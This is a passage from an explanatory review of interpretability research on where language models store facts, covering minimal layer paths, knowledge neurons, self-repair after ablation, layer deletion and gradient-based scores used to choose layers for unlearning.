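| Gupta and colleagues | Position that predicts the answer | First layer where the answer ranks first | Layer 15 or 20 of 32 |
| Fartale and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | Difference in activations between recall and reasoning prompts | Layers 0 to 6 of 28 |

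A difference in activation size between two sets of prompts doesn't show whether an activation contains the answer. The difference could come from the wording of the questions or the type of task, both of which can affect activations well before the model retrieves anything. This study's finding about early layers therefore doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues' finding about middle layers, because this study measures how the model's activity varies with the type of prompt, while theirs measures how far the model has progressed toward the answer.

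The claim about layers 0 to 6 also has weak support within the study. The cross-validated results list layers 3 to 6, 8 to 15, 17, 19 and 25 as specialised for recall, which covers much of the model, and layers 1 and 2 as specialised for reasoning. Disabling the recall components lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by about 2%, while disabling random components lowered each by 2%. But the intervention combined selected layers, heads and neurons, so it didn't test the first seven layers as a group. With 30 recall prompts, a loss of 15 percentage points is only four or five answers. The abstract mentions three model families, but the experimental setup describes only the one Qwen model.

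The subject's own tokens provide better evidence that lookup happens early. Hochman and colleagues found that, on average, the vector at these tokens needs no further processing after the first quarter of the layers. The answer can still become readable at the final token only in layer 15 or 20, because attention has to extract the attribute and carry it to that token.

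## Is a fact stored in one layer or spread over many?

Hochman and colleagues searched for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can answer a question about it, and in doing so found where lookup ends. They call this set a minimal attribute-computation path because the model fails to answer if any layer in it is left out. If most paths had a single layer, we could fairly say that a fact is stored in one place. Most have several, but this is weaker evidence that storage is spread out than it seems.

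### Searching for the smallest set of layers

The search uses two operations. The first, locking, finds where the path ends. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the researchers copy the vectors at the name's tokens after some layer and paste them over the vectors at the same tokens in every higher layer. The final token can still attend to the name, but the name gets no further processing. The path ends at the earliest layer where the name can be locked and the model still answers "German", which is layer 9 for this prompt.

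The second operation, isolation, tests which of the layers up to that point matter. It needs another prompt whose subject has the same type, length and position, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". The researchers feed the clean embedding of "Angela Merkel" directly into the first layer of a candidate path, and each path layer's output into the next. Every bypassed layer receives activations from the Gates run, so a later token that attends to the name in one of those layers receives information about Gates. The model did not need the bypassed layers if it still answers "German", but it needed at least one of them if it switches to "English".

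Testing every subset of 32 layers would take more than four billion runs per prompt, so a greedy search takes the longest jump that works at each step. From the Merkel embedding, a jump into layer 5 produces the wrong answer, "English", so the search jumps to layer 4, the highest layer that works. From layer 4, the longest jump that works is to layer 8. The search stops when locking the newest layer's output gives the right answer, or when the path reaches layer 9. To look for a second path, the researchers remove the layer 9 limit so that jumps can land anywhere in the model.

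### Several layers, and often a second route

They ran the search on 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly with a one-token answer.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the first path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the first path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
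| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average length of the second path, counting the embedding | 9.47 | 10.47 |

A single layer is seldom enough in either model. The claim that paths are non-contiguous holds for most facts in Qwen, but two thirds of the first paths in LLaMA skip no layers. The average path in LLaMA ends at layer 4.61, which makes about 5.6 layers available when counting from 0, and it uses 4.9 of them. The average path in Qwen uses about 7 of 9. In LLaMA, then, a name typically has to go through the first five or so layers in order.

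The second paths are more surprising because they suggest that much deeper layers can serve the same function. The researchers could also join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer for about a third of the prompts in each model. A greedy search misses many combinations, so they treat their count of alternative paths as a lower bound.

The depth of these paths depends on the method. In a control experiment, the researchers fed the bypassed layers an earlier clean vector instead of Gates's activations. Path lengths hardly changed, but the average endpoint of LLaMA's second paths moved from layer 13.93 to layer 17.73. The researchers suggest that conflicting information about Gates forces the model to reach "German" earlier. They leave open whether a model ever uses the deeper layers this way without intervention, or whether the second paths are just remnants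 of training.

### Does a needed layer store part of the fact?

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store factual knowledge across the parameters of multiple layers. But by their definitions, a layer on a minimal path may extract part of the attribute from the weights, prepare the name's vector for that extraction, or convert an attribute that is already there into a form that later layers can read. The layer stores part of the fact only in the first case.

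Two toy models show why the search can't distinguish these cases. In the first, layer 1 combines "Angela" with "Merkel", a neuron in layer 2 responds to the combination by adding "German", and layer 3 moves "German" into the entries that the final token reads. In the second, each of the three layers adds 0.6 to the score of "German", which must exceed the 1.5 score of "English". All three layers are needed, because together they add 1.8 and any two add only 1.2. The minimal path is layers 1, 2 and 3 in both models, but the first stores the fact entirely in layer 2 and the second stores a third of it in each layer. The synthetic transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues are a trained example of the first kind, since their MLP is needed for recall but does not hold the facts.

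Some follow-up experiments suggest that path layers do more than supply the attribute. In one, the researchers pasted the finished vector from the end of the path into all higher layers and gave the lower layers Gates's activations. The model still failed on 44.5% of the first paths in LLaMA and 56.05% in Qwen, which means that other tokens also needed information about Merkel from earlier layers. For about 15% of all paths, they needed clean information from the name as early as layer 0. The researchers had not expected this, because the model should not have computed the attribute by then. The other tokens presumably read information about the name itself at that depth, unless the embeddings already encode the attribute.

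These early layers might identify who the name refers to. The researchers tested this with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into an unrelated prompt and has the model describe what it represents. The model reproduced the full name from at least one vector along the path in only 12.9% of cases for LLaMA and 9.1% for Qwen. This is some evidence against the idea that paths consist mostly of name recognition. But a vector could identify Merkel well enough for the next layer to use even if the Patchscopes prompt can't turn it back into her name.

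The path results therefore show that no single layer takes in a raw name and returns the answer, but one layer could still store the association and depend on neighbouring layers to prepare its input and refine its output.

### The same fact in different words

A fact stored in one place should be found there however someone phrases the question. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on "knowledge neurons", the MLP neurons that a gradient-based score ranks as most responsible for the correct answer to a query. They took facts with several paraphrased queries each, found the knowledge neurons for every paraphrase, and computed a consistency score:

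$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{neurons selected by more than one paraphrase}}{\text{neurons selected by any paraphrase}}$$

Suppose three paraphrases select neurons {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 7}. Two of the seven neurons appear more than once, so the consistency is 2/7, or 0.29.

Facts with a consistency score below a threshold count as inconsistent. Three localisation methods agreed in classing 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8B as inconsistent, compared with 42% in the older GPT-2 and 55% in the older LLaMA2-7B. These percentages depend on the threshold, so the scores are more informative. In LLaMA3-8B, even the facts classed as consistent had an average score of only 0.16 to 0.19, and the inconsistent ones averaged 0.03, so hardly any fact in that model has a fixed set of knowledge neurons.

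Low overlap could also mean that the scoring method is noisy. Using three methods helps only a little, since all of them build on integrated gradients and may share its errors. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient while a neuron's activation rises from a baseline to its actual value. An erasure experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers set the weights of one query's knowledge neurons to zero and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the erasure worked on that query and on its paraphrases.

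| Facts in LLaMA3-8B | Neurons erased | Same query | Paraphrases | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One query's | 0.28 | 0.30 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | One query's | 0.34 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | All paraphrases' | 0.36 | 0.40 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons selected for one wording almost never affected the answers to other wordings. Erasing the neurons for all the paraphrases together did, but it also more than doubled perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text. It is therefore hard to say that this removed only one fact. Erasure also had limited success on the original query, which suggests that the selected neurons are only part of the mechanism even for a single wording.

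Chen and colleagues infer that knowledge neurons belong to queries rather than facts, and that attention selects which of them to use. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores for a query, the activations of its knowledge neurons fell sharply, while other neurons changed much less. These findings are still compatible with a fact being stored in one layer, because two paraphrases could select entirely different neurons in that layer and have a consistency of zero.

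Some recent work points toward greater concentration. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for single neurons tied to particular entities, and reports that using several top-ranked neurons instead of one helped only marginally in one of its main experiments. The evidence is strongest for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and rests on two prompts per entity. The researchers also tuned the intervention strength separately for each entity, which they acknowledge can make the results look better than they are. Even if the model reliably recognised Merkel through one neuron, the link from her to German could still be stored elsewhere, or in many places.

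### Starting from the relation

The location that causal tracing finds also depends on which part of the prompt is corrupted. Researchers normally add noise to the subject, but Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, corrupted the relation instead. In the Merkel prompt, the noise would go on "mother tongue" rather than the name. Across the 1,207 statements they traced in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the important locations moved to higher MLP layers and to attention in the middle and upper layers.

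Wei and colleagues also edited facts from the entity side and the relation side. Edits aimed at the relation succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases when tested from the relation side, but in only 16% to 31% when tested from the entity side. Edits aimed at the entity transferred much better, succeeding in 91% to 97% of cases when tested from the relation side, although they were less robust to rephrasing. Wei and colleagues conclude that a model represents entities and relations separately and does not store a fact as one unit.

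The tracing result has a simpler explanation. Noise on "Angela Merkel" removes the information about who the question concerns, so tracing finds the activations that carry her identity and attributes. Noise on "mother tongue" removes the information about what the question asks, so tracing finds the activations that carry the request. On the three-stage account, these two kinds of information would travel by different routes even if a single MLP stored the link between Merkel and German. The experiment shows that the traced location depends on which information the noise removes. This is a good reason not to assume that the whole fact is stored there, but it doesn't show that attention weights store half of it.

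### When other layers compensate

Self-repair can hide how much a layer contributes when it is disabled, even though disabling it seems like a more direct test. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) estimated how much self-repair hides, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They measured each layer's importance at the final token in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond.

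One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because disabling a layer should also harm the layers that build on it. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. The later layers were making up part of the loss:

$$\text{observed loss} = \text{direct effect} - \text{compensation}$$

In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, deleting a layer that adds 2.0 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6.

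The compensation comes from both attention layers and MLPs. When the researchers disabled attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLPs normally push the preferred answer down, and they pushed less once the answer was weaker. Attention accounted for more of the compensation after deletions in early layers, and at layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from the MLPs. Some researchers had suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, teaches models to compensate, but the Chinchilla model had been trained without it.

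Compensation is also unreliable. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* tested individual attention heads on general training text, across several model families and sizes. Later components usually did not restore the full effect. The amount they restored varied greatly between prompts, and on some prompts they overcorrected. Researchers therefore can't apply a fixed correction to deletion results.

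Compensation after an ablation doesn't prove that the model holds backup copies of a fact, because a late MLP can compensate by no longer suppressing "German" even if it stores nothing about Merkel. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some components already act as counterweights to others in the intact model. On this account, disabling a component removes what its counterweight was responding to, and no other component steps in as a replacement. The evidence includes seven attention heads from the John and Mary task, all of them counterweights. That task involves no stored fact, so we don't yet know how much of the compensation in factual recall works the same way.

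The token position of the measurement matters too. McGrath and colleagues disabled layers at the final token, where attention extracts the attribute. They left the name's vector untouched, so a second attention layer could have read "German" from the same place as the first. The model would then have two routes to one copy of the fact. Hochman and colleagues intervened on the tokens of the name, so the second paths they found are better evidence of redundancy in lookup.

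### Deleting whole layers

The bluntest test is to remove a whole layer and ask the model many factual questions. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) did this for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in turn, setting the layer's attention and MLP weights to zero so that it added nothing to the residual stream. The paper tested factual recall with 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and compared the results with those on two sets of mathematics problems.

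No single layer was critical for factual recall, where the largest drops in accuracy were between 10% and 30%. In mathematics, removing layer 23 of Qwen or layers 15 and 18 of Llama reduced accuracy by as much as 60% to 80%. The pattern was the same in the base models and in versions with three kinds of further training. Other deletion studies also find sharp drops on reasoning tasks. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports sharp drops in mathematics when middle and deep layers are removed, and *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) finds that the layers where sharp drops occur vary with the model and the task.

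The earliest layers are an exception. Qwen could not produce coherent text without layer 1, and Llama could not if either of its first two layers was missing. Removing only the MLP from one of these layers was enough to cause complete failure. The models could hardly have answered trivia questions after that, so the range of 10% to 30% presumably describes the remaining layers. These failures are weak evidence that the first layers are the main store of facts, because the deletions also destroyed the models' ability to form sentences.

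The scoring may also have made the drops look smaller than they were. An answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it, and some Llama versions were prompted to think step by step. A damaged model that listed several candidates could still have scored a point.

These results seem to conflict with the minimal-path experiments, in which Hochman and colleagues found that nearly all of the first five or so layers of the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, were necessary. The results differ because Hochman and colleagues froze the name's vector at the end of the path, so if layer 3 was removed, no higher layer could make up for it. Nepal and colleagues left all the other layers running. If later layers can do similar work on the name, we would expect a layer to be necessary in the first setup but nearly dispensable in the second.

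Two other studies use deletion more selectively. *DART-ing Through the Drift* (2026) pruned each layer of LLaMA-3.2-3B to 70% sparsity, one layer at a time, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Pruning early layers often lowered accuracy across subjects, while pruning later layers often had no effect or raised it. The researchers think that later layers hold more topic-specific knowledge and that removing some of it reduces interference. The same result would appear if the later layers contributed little to these questions. *PruneCD* (2025) deleted single layers from Llama models and selected those whose removal lowered scores the most on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It treats these layers as the most responsible for factual knowledge. However, some layers will always rank highest, even if the differences are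 small, and a lower score could reflect a general loss of ability rather than lost knowledge.

### One fact, one relation or an average

Nepal and colleagues' flat profile is consistent with facts being spread over many layers, but also with every fact sitting in exactly one layer, because it shows average accuracy on 1,000 questions. Suppose a model with 32 layers stored each fact in a single layer, with the facts divided evenly among the layers. Deleting any one layer would then eliminate about 3% of the answers, and no layer would look critical. A model that stored a copy of every fact in several layers would also show small, even losses. To tell these models apart, one would have to check which questions fail after each deletion. In the first model, a different set of questions would fail each time.

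The opposite mistake is also possible. If every name has to pass through the same early layers before lookup can begin, an average over many facts will have a clear peak there, even if those layers store none of them. This could partly explain the almost unbroken paths in LLaMA.

Individual facts also vary more than the averages show. In both LLaMA and Qwen, some first paths don't end until layer 15 or even 20. Causal tracing suggests similar variation, since the peaks Hase and colleagues computed for 652 facts are scattered over many layers.

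Hochman and colleagues compared relations with at least 50 prompts each and found that different relations used different sets of layers. In some cases, a broad relation, such as the continent a place belongs to, needed fewer layers than a specific one, such as a company's headquarters. There are only a few continents to choose from, so a rough representation of the subject may be enough. But the order of the relations by number of layers needed changed between LLaMA and Qwen, and between first and second paths in the same model, so we can't assume that a layer range that suits a relation in one model will suit it in another.

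For someone who wants to edit a single fact, only the concentration of that fact matters, and an average over other facts may point to the wrong layer. Unlearning usually targets a forget set of hundreds of examples, with one score per layer summarizing all of them. A high score may mean that many of the facts are stored in that layer, or only that they all depend on the same processing step. If the scores are similar across layers, each fact may still be concentrated in one layer, with different facts in different layers.

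## How is knowledge density calculated from gradients, and what does it measure?

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026) introduced knowledge density in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* for KUnBR, an unlearning method that concentrates its training on the highest-scoring blocks of layers. They interpret a layer's score as the proportion of the model's "forgettable" knowledge that resides there, but the score only measures how strongly the loss on the forget set responds to small changes in the layer's weights.

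### From gradients to block scores

Each example in the forget set has a question $x$ and the answer $y$ that the model should forget. The calculation starts from the usual loss, $L = -\log p(y \mid x)$, and a backward pass gives the gradient of this loss for every weight. The raw score of layer $l$ is

$$K_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert \nabla_{\theta_l} L(x_i, y_i)\big\rVert_1$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\theta_l$ stands for all the weights in the layer, attention as well as MLP. The L1 norm, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$, adds up absolute values, so gradients of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 have a norm of 0.8. Dividing by the total over all $H$ layers turns the raw score into a share, which is the layer's knowledge density:

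$$D_l = \frac{K_l}{\sum_{j=1}^{H} K_j}$$

The formula takes the norm of each example's gradient before averaging, so gradients from different facts don't cancel. If one fact has a gradient of 0.3 on some weight and another has −0.3, that weight adds 0.3 to the layer's score, whereas averaging the gradients first would give zero. This matters when reimplementing the score, because ordinary training code combines the gradients of a whole batch before returning them.

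KUnBR then splits the model into $M$ blocks of $\lfloor H/M \rfloor$ adjacent layers and adds up the densities within each block. Suppose a model has eight layers with raw scores of 2, 3, 5, 6, 4, 3, 7 and 10, which sum to 40. Blocks of two layers have the following densities.

| Block | Layers | Raw scores | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 2, 3 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 5, 6 | 27.5% |
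| 3 | 5 and 6 | 4, 3 | 17.5% |
| 4 | 7 and 8 | 7, 10 | 42.5% |

Block 4 has by far the highest density, but Guo, Wen and colleagues exclude any block that contains one of the model's last two layers because they think the scores there are misleading. That leaves block 2 ranked first.

The choice of block size can matter as much as the scores. With two blocks of four layers, the same model would have densities of 40% and 60%, and the exclusion would leave only the first block, whatever its score. In the main experiments, the researchers used eight blocks and selected six. LLaMA3-8B has 32 layers, so each block has four, and excluding the last block removes four layers rather than two. That leaves seven candidate blocks for six places, so the density ranking only determines which one is left out. The formula also leaves some layers without a block when $M$ does not divide $H$ evenly. For example,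 a 28-layer model split into eight blocks would have three layers per block and four layers left over.

KUnBR starts with a warm-up that trains all the weights with Gradient Difference, the basic unlearning method from the first section. It then computes the densities on the warmed-up model, without changing any weights, and picks blocks from that model. We should therefore read the scores as describing a model that has already begun to suppress some of the facts, rather than the original model.

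### From a large gradient to much knowledge

Guo, Wen and colleagues base their case for the score on Geva and colleagues' description of MLPs as key-value memories and Hong and colleagues' 2024 finding that unlearning mainly changes the MLPs. They conclude that the size of a layer's gradients on the forget set is an intuitive measure of how much target knowledge the layer contains. Elsewhere they describe the score more modestly, as the degree to which a layer's weights need to change for the model to unlearn the forget set.

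The modest description is closer to what the formula supports. Suppose we may change each weight in layer $l$ by at most a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. To a first approximation, the largest rise in the loss that we can produce on one fact is

$$\Delta L_{\max} \approx \varepsilon\,\big\lVert \nabla_{\theta_l} L\big\rVert_1$$

We get this rise by moving every weight by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient. The raw score is the average rise over the forget set, divided by $\varepsilon$. So changing a layer with twice the density has twice the effect on the answers, provided that the changes are small and each fact gets its own best change. A real update has to work for all the facts at once, so the average overstates what it can achieve. Of the three meanings of "the fact is in layer 12", density is relevant only to the one about intervention, and only when the intervention is very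 small.

The three-layer toy model, with its backup neuron in layer 2, shows how leverage and storage can differ. We can treat the layer 3 attention head as a single matrix that always attends to the name.

| Layer | What it does | Raw score | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Links Merkel to German | 0.72 | 44% |
| 2 | Holds an idle copy of the link | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | Copies the answer to the final token | 0.91 | 56% |

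The signal passed back from the output is −0.168 for "German" and 0.168 for "English", and their absolute values sum to 0.336. In layer 3, this signal multiplies every entry of the head's input vector, (0.9, 0.2, 1.6, 0). The entries sum to 2.7, so the layer scores 0.336 × 2.7 = 0.91. In layer 1, the value columns contribute 0.336 × 1.6 = 0.54 and the keys another 0.18, for a total of 0.72. Layer 3 therefore has the highest density, even though it stores nothing about Merkel and would copy any answer equally well. The layer with a spare copy of the fact scores zero.

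The KUnBR paper argues that existing unlearning methods mostly change a few "cover layers", which suppress the answer while the knowledge remains elsewhere. This is in tension with using gradients to locate knowledge, because those methods also follow the gradient on the forget set. If that gradient were largest where the knowledge is, they should already change those layers the most. One possible explanation is that cover layers form during training and then block the gradient from reaching other layers, which is the problem KUnBR is designed to avoid. But KUnBR measures density after the warm-up, when cover layers may already have started to form, so the same obstruction could distort the scores.

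### Facts the model knows well count least

The gradient starts at the output, and its size there depends on how confident the model is. For the softmax, the derivative of the loss with respect to the right answer's logit is $p - 1$, and for every other token it is that token's own probability. The probabilities of the other tokens add up to $1 - p$, so the L1 norm at the output is

$$(1-p) + (1-p) = 2(1-p)$$

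| Probability of the right answer | L1 norm at the output |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 |

The backward pass multiplies these values by other quantities, so the weight gradients do not keep exactly the same ratios. But other things being equal, a fact to which the model assigns probability 0.99 contributes one fiftieth as much as a fact at 0.5. If fifty facts at 0.99 depended on one layer and a single fact at 0.5 depended on another, the two layers would have equal densities.

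Dividing by the total largely corrects for this when the forget set contains one fact, because the model's confidence scales every layer's score by roughly the same factor and the shares hardly change. It doesn't when the set contains many facts, because the uncertain ones dominate the average and the density profile mostly describes them.

A fact that the model has never learned gets almost the largest possible weight, and forget sets often contain such facts. Before any unlearning, LLaMA3-8B correctly answered 99.3% of the questions about invented birthdays, but only 54.7% to 65.6% of those in the other three datasets that Guo, Wen and colleagues used. The model therefore did not know, or could not reliably express, the answers to at least a third of the questions in those three datasets, and the gradients from these questions would count heavily in the score.

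The warm-up is a partial defence because it lowers the model's confidence in the target answers, so a fact that drops from 0.99 to 0.5 gains normal influence on the score. But the facts that the warm-up has already suppressed then count the most, while those that remain at high probability still count the least, even though they are the ones KUnBR most needs to find.

We could also defend the score as a measure of how much a small change to the weights affects the loss. When $p$ is close to 1, the loss is almost flat, so a small change has little effect. The score then accurately reflects the effect of the first step of unlearning but is a poor guide to the total change required. Attribution patching fails in the same way on confident predictions.

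### The same function with a different score

A score for the amount of knowledge in a layer should change only if the layer's behaviour does, but knowledge density can change even when the behaviour stays the same. For example, if we multiply the up-projection $A$ of a gated MLP, $B((A\mathbf{x}) \odot \sigma(G\mathbf{x}))$, by 4 and divide the down-projection $B$ by 4, the two changes cancel. The MLP returns the same output for every input, so the model assigns the same probability to every answer.

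The gradients do change. A weight in $A$ is now four times as large, so a given absolute change to it has only a quarter of the effect, and its gradient shrinks by a factor of 4. The gradients in $B$ grow by the same factor, and those in $G$ stay the same. If each of the three matrices initially contributed 1 to the raw score, the layer's score rises from 3 to 0.25 + 1 + 4 = 5.25. In an eight-layer model where every layer scored 3, this layer's density would rise from 12.5% to 20%, although the knowledge stored in the model has not changed.

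In practice, nobody rescales the layers of a trained model like this. A model's layers share an architecture and a training recipe, which may keep their scales similar, and Guo, Wen and colleagues only compare layers within one model. They also found their default settings usable on both LLaMA3-8B and Zephyr-7B. However, the score can't be used to tell whether the scales are similar enough, and a moderate imbalance could change the order of two blocks with close scores.

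One remedy is to multiply each gradient by its weight before taking the absolute value. The rescaling makes each weight in $A$ four times as large and its gradient a quarter as large, so their product is unchanged. This product estimates how much the loss would change if we set the weight to zero, so it is arguably a better indication of whether the weight holds something the model uses.

### Target facts or general language processing

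The formula uses only the forget set. Weights that parse the question, combine the parts of a name, or format the answer can also have large gradients, although only the lookup step is specific to the fact. A layer that almost every prompt depends on will therefore score high for almost any forget set.

Guo, Wen and colleagues leave the retain set out of the score on purpose, because the score should indicate how much the weights have to change to unlearn the forget set. They use the retain set during training, where it can limit the harm from training a badly chosen block but can't switch training to a better one.

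Computing the same score on unrelated text would give a baseline. For example, ordinary text might produce block densities of 10%, 30%, 10% and 50% in the eight-layer model above.

| Block | Density on the forget set | Density on ordinary text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 10% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 27.5% | 30% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 10% | 1.75 |
| 4 | 42.5% | 50% | 0.85 |

Block 2, which ranked first after the exclusion, is slightly less important for the forget set than for text in general, and block 3 is now the best candidate. Without a baseline, we can't tell whether a real density profile is closer to this case or to one where the forget set has a profile of its own.

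A baseline only helps if different weights handle memorisation and generalisation. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) argues that the components for the two are inevitably entangled in normally trained models, which would put a fundamental limit on any unlearning after training. If this is right, even a block with a high ratio would contain much that the model needs for other purposes.

### The surge in the last two layers

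Guo, Wen and colleagues observed that density rises sharply in the last two layers of their models. They hypothesise that this happens because those layers help generate the output, not because they store more knowledge. Their evidence is that unlearning worked poorly when they updated only those two layers. Selecting blocks near the output also hardly lowered accuracy on the forget set.

Their explanation is plausible. The last layers act almost directly on the logits, and everything the model has retrieved by then passes through them, much as the answer passes through the copying head in the toy model. Causal tracing has a similar problem, because restoring the last layer's vector always recovers the answer. If the researchers had kept the last layers, those layers would probably have ranked high for almost any forget set.

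However, excluding these layers weakens the interpretation of the scores, because it implies that a layer's position can make its gradient large. The formula doesn't limit this effect to two layers, and attention heads that extract the attribute may sit several layers earlier. The effect could therefore also bias the scores of the remaining layers, changing more gradually from one layer to the next.

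The evidence for an artefact also comes from interventions. Training only the last two layers gave poor unlearning, but those layers could still hold part of the knowledge, since other layers might hold the rest. If we judge whether a layer holds real knowledge by whether training it removes the answers, we need to test other high-density layers the same way before we can trust their density.

### Integrated gradients for single neurons

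The problem with confident predictions has a well-known remedy. Integrated gradients also samples the gradient at lower activations, where the loss is still steep. Dai and colleagues used this approach in 2021 to look for "knowledge neurons" in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, use a similar score to choose which parts of MLPs to train during unlearning in newer models that predict the next token. For a neuron $n$ with activation $\beta_i$ on example $i$, and $m$ steps, the score is

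$$\text{Att}(n) = \sum_i \frac{\beta_i}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \log p(y_i \mid x_i, a)}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = \frac{j}{m}\beta_i}$$

(The formula in *SIMU* uses the loss, $-\log p$, which reverses the sign. With $\log p$, a neuron that supports the answer gets a positive score.)

With many small steps, neuron A in the toy model scores 0.51, the true effect of removing it, whereas attribution patching gave 0.27. The improvement is much larger in the confident version of the model, where the true effect is 0.69 and attribution patching gave 0.003. Five steps, the number *SIMU* used in most of its settings, give about 0.35 in that version, which is about half the true value but more than a hundred times the attribution patching estimate.

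Multiplying the gradient by the activation also removes the scaling problem. If an activation inside the MLP becomes four times as large and the following weights a quarter as large, the gradient with respect to the activation falls by a factor of 4 and the product stays the same. Knowledge density needs only one backward pass per example, while integrated gradients, applied literally, needs $m$ passes per example for each neuron.

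Agarwal and colleagues select every neuron whose score exceeds a fraction $t$ of the highest score in its own layer. Each layer therefore contributes at least one neuron, even if its best score is tiny, so scores used this way don't show which layers matter most. The rule is also sensitive to outliers. With $t = 0.3$, it selects only one neuron from a layer with scores of 10, 1, 1 and 1, but it would select all four if the top score were 2.

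The rule selected about 1% of the neurons in LLaMA2-7B and 70% to 90% in the smaller OLMo-1B. The authors take this as a sign that the forget set's signal is more concentrated in LLaMA, but a few extreme scores per layer in LLaMA could produce the same contrast. Their "neurons" are entries of the MLP's output vector (4,096 per layer in LLaMA2-7B), not the key-value pairs that Geva and colleagues described.

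Integrated gradients alone does not separate target facts from other processing. When Agarwal and colleagues ran the selection on both sets in OLMo-1B, they labelled 1,768 neurons as relevant only to the forget set and 14,968 as relevant to both, although the paper's counts don't fully agree. Much of the overlap was in the middle layers. Some overlap is natural because the two sets contained very similar examples. Leaving the shared neurons out of training gave slightly worse results than including them.

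### Comparing forget and retain gradients

*To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses the retain set to decide where to train. Its dataset separates facts about the same subject into those a model should forget and those it should keep. For example, a model should forget where J. K. Rowling lives but keep her best-known work. Both kinds of question require the model to recognise the name, so comparing their gradients should help filter out that shared step.

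Their method, MemFlex, starts by replacing each answer in the forget set with a random one and computing the gradient of the loss on this wrong answer. It repeats this with five random answers and averages the gradients into $G_{\text{forget}}$. The same procedure on the facts to keep gives $G_{\text{retain}}$. For each module, or component of the network, MemFlex then computes the cosine between the two gradients:

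$$\cos = \frac{\langle G_{\text{forget}}, G_{\text{retain}}\rangle}{\lVert G_{\text{forget}}\rVert\,\lVert G_{\text{retain}}\rVert}$$

It selects a module if the cosine is below a threshold $\mu$ and the average size of the forget gradient is above a threshold $\sigma$. Training then changes only the selected modules.

Suppose that two modules have the same forget gradient, (3, 4), but their retain gradients are (4, 3) and (−4, 3). The cosines between the forget and retain gradients are then 24/25 = 0.96 and 0. Knowledge density would be the same for both modules, because the L1 norm of the forget gradient is 7 in each. MemFlex with a threshold of, say, 0.5 would choose only the second module. In the first, a step that made the model worse at the facts to forget would also make it worse at the facts to keep. A negative cosine would be better still, because a small step that made the model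 worse at the facts to forget would make it better at the facts to keep.

The random answers also solve part of the confidence problem. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, a random answer has a probability near zero, so the norm at the output is close to 2 instead of 0.02. Averaging over five draws cuts the gradient toward each random token to a fifth, but leaves the gradient against the right answer at full strength. Well-known facts therefore no longer count for less, but facts the model never learned still produce gradients just as large.

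Rescaling can still move a module across $\sigma$, because it changes the size of the gradient in a weight matrix. Within a single matrix, it scales both gradients equally, so it doesn't change the cosine. The cosine also reduces a whole module to one number. If half of a module's weights serve both groups of facts and the other half serve only the forget set, the cosine will be intermediate, and MemFlex will train all of the module or none of it, depending on the threshold.

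### When random weights work as well

None of these comparisons shows whether choosing weights by gradient helps. The most direct test is to replace the chosen weights with randomly selected ones and change nothing else. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) ran this test on SalUn, an unlearning method, using the image classifier ResNet-18 in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. SalUn ranks weights by the absolute size of their gradient on the forget set and, in the tested setting, trains only the top half, a selection called a saliency mask.

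The model had to forget one class of images, such as cats, from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Starting from the same trained model, the researchers compared the saliency mask with a random mask of the same size and with no mask, using the same loss, learning rate and number of training passes. They repeated this for all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten of the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, with three random seeds per dataset. In all three conditions, the model stopped predicting the forgotten class.

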